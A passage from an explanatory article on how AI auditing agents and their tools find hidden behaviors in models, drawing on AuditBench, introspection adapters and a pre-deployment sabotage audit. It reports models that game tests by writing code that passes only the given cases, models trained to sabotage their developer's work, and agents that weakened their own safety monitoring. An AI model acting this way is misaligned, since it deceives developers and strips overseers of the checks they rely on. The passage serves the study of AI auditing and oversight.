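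Engineers who saw many false alarms from a scanner stopped believing the correct ones, whereas the agent relied too heavily on noisy output, much like the overconfident data scientists. If a company replaces skeptical engineers with agents, a noisy tool may therefore get more use and do more harm.

The third problem was that agents drew the wrong conclusions from the evidence they had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The philosophy students had the same difficulty when they found something interesting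 with the logit lens but could not say what followed from it.

A tool with clearer output can help here. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behavior in plain sentences. AuditBench's standard agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. The advantage may be smaller, since scaffolded text completion reached 58.0% in Sheshadri and colleagues' results. The add-on's output also still needs interpretation. When applied to a model with 52 planted habits that all served one hidden aim, the add-on revealed 16 of the habits but never the aim.

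### Would a stronger agent close the gap?

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then, and they note that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. There seems to be no published rerun of AuditBench with a much stronger agent, so evidence on this has to come from other tasks.

*EnvOS* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software, on tasks in which the situation changed without notice. Half of the attempts included an extra panel at the step where the agent reviewed its work. The panel raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 1 task in 10 to 9 in 10. If the panel had made no difference, the chance of all eight changed results favoring it would have been less than 1%. The stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 10 tasks with or without the panel. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus never needs such help, but on these tasks, switching to the stronger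 model helped about as much as adding the panel.

Extra information may still distract a more capable agent, though. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), several models looked for faults in a scientific benchmark, first from its definition alone and then with added summaries of how other agents had attempted it. With the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exactly identified more of the known faults, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which is larger than Sonnet, identified fewer. On a different benchmark, full programs from earlier attempts were more informative than short summaries. So even if an agent can operate a tool easily, the information the tool provides still matters.

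Designing tools for agents differs somewhat from designing them for people. An agent seems to need a tool that tries varied inputs without being told to, leaves out weak evidence, and keeps a record of what it has already done. Most engineers would welcome these features too, but an agent doesn't need an attractive screen or a gentle tutorial.

### What remains for people

Someone still has to decide what the agent should look for. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the agent knew it was looking for one. A company with a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or whether to look for flattery, sabotage or bad medical advice. An agent can suggest possibilities, but the choice depends on who will use the product and which failures the company considers unacceptable.

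Someone also has to judge the agent's answer. AuditBench counted an investigation as a success if one of ten guesses was right, and the researchers could recognize the right one because they had planted the behavior. An engineer given the same ten guesses would have to work out which, if any, to believe.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show how much this step can matter. They ran a version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The automated report exposed only one of the three. A human auditor found the other two within two hours by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The auditing agent had usually described the bad behavior correctly in its notes on single conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarized about 2,100 of them. Even the two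 harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Better summaries might fix this particular fault.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents pursuing a task had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is another reason not to leave the judgment entirely to agents.

Even when an agent's answer is correct, people still have to decide what to do about it. The auditor in Anthropic's experiment was more than 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs and wrote, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." In a real audit, somebody else would have decided whether to follow that recommendation. An agent can estimate how likely a fault is and how long a repair would take, but the company's managers have to decide how much risk to other people they will accept to keep a release date.
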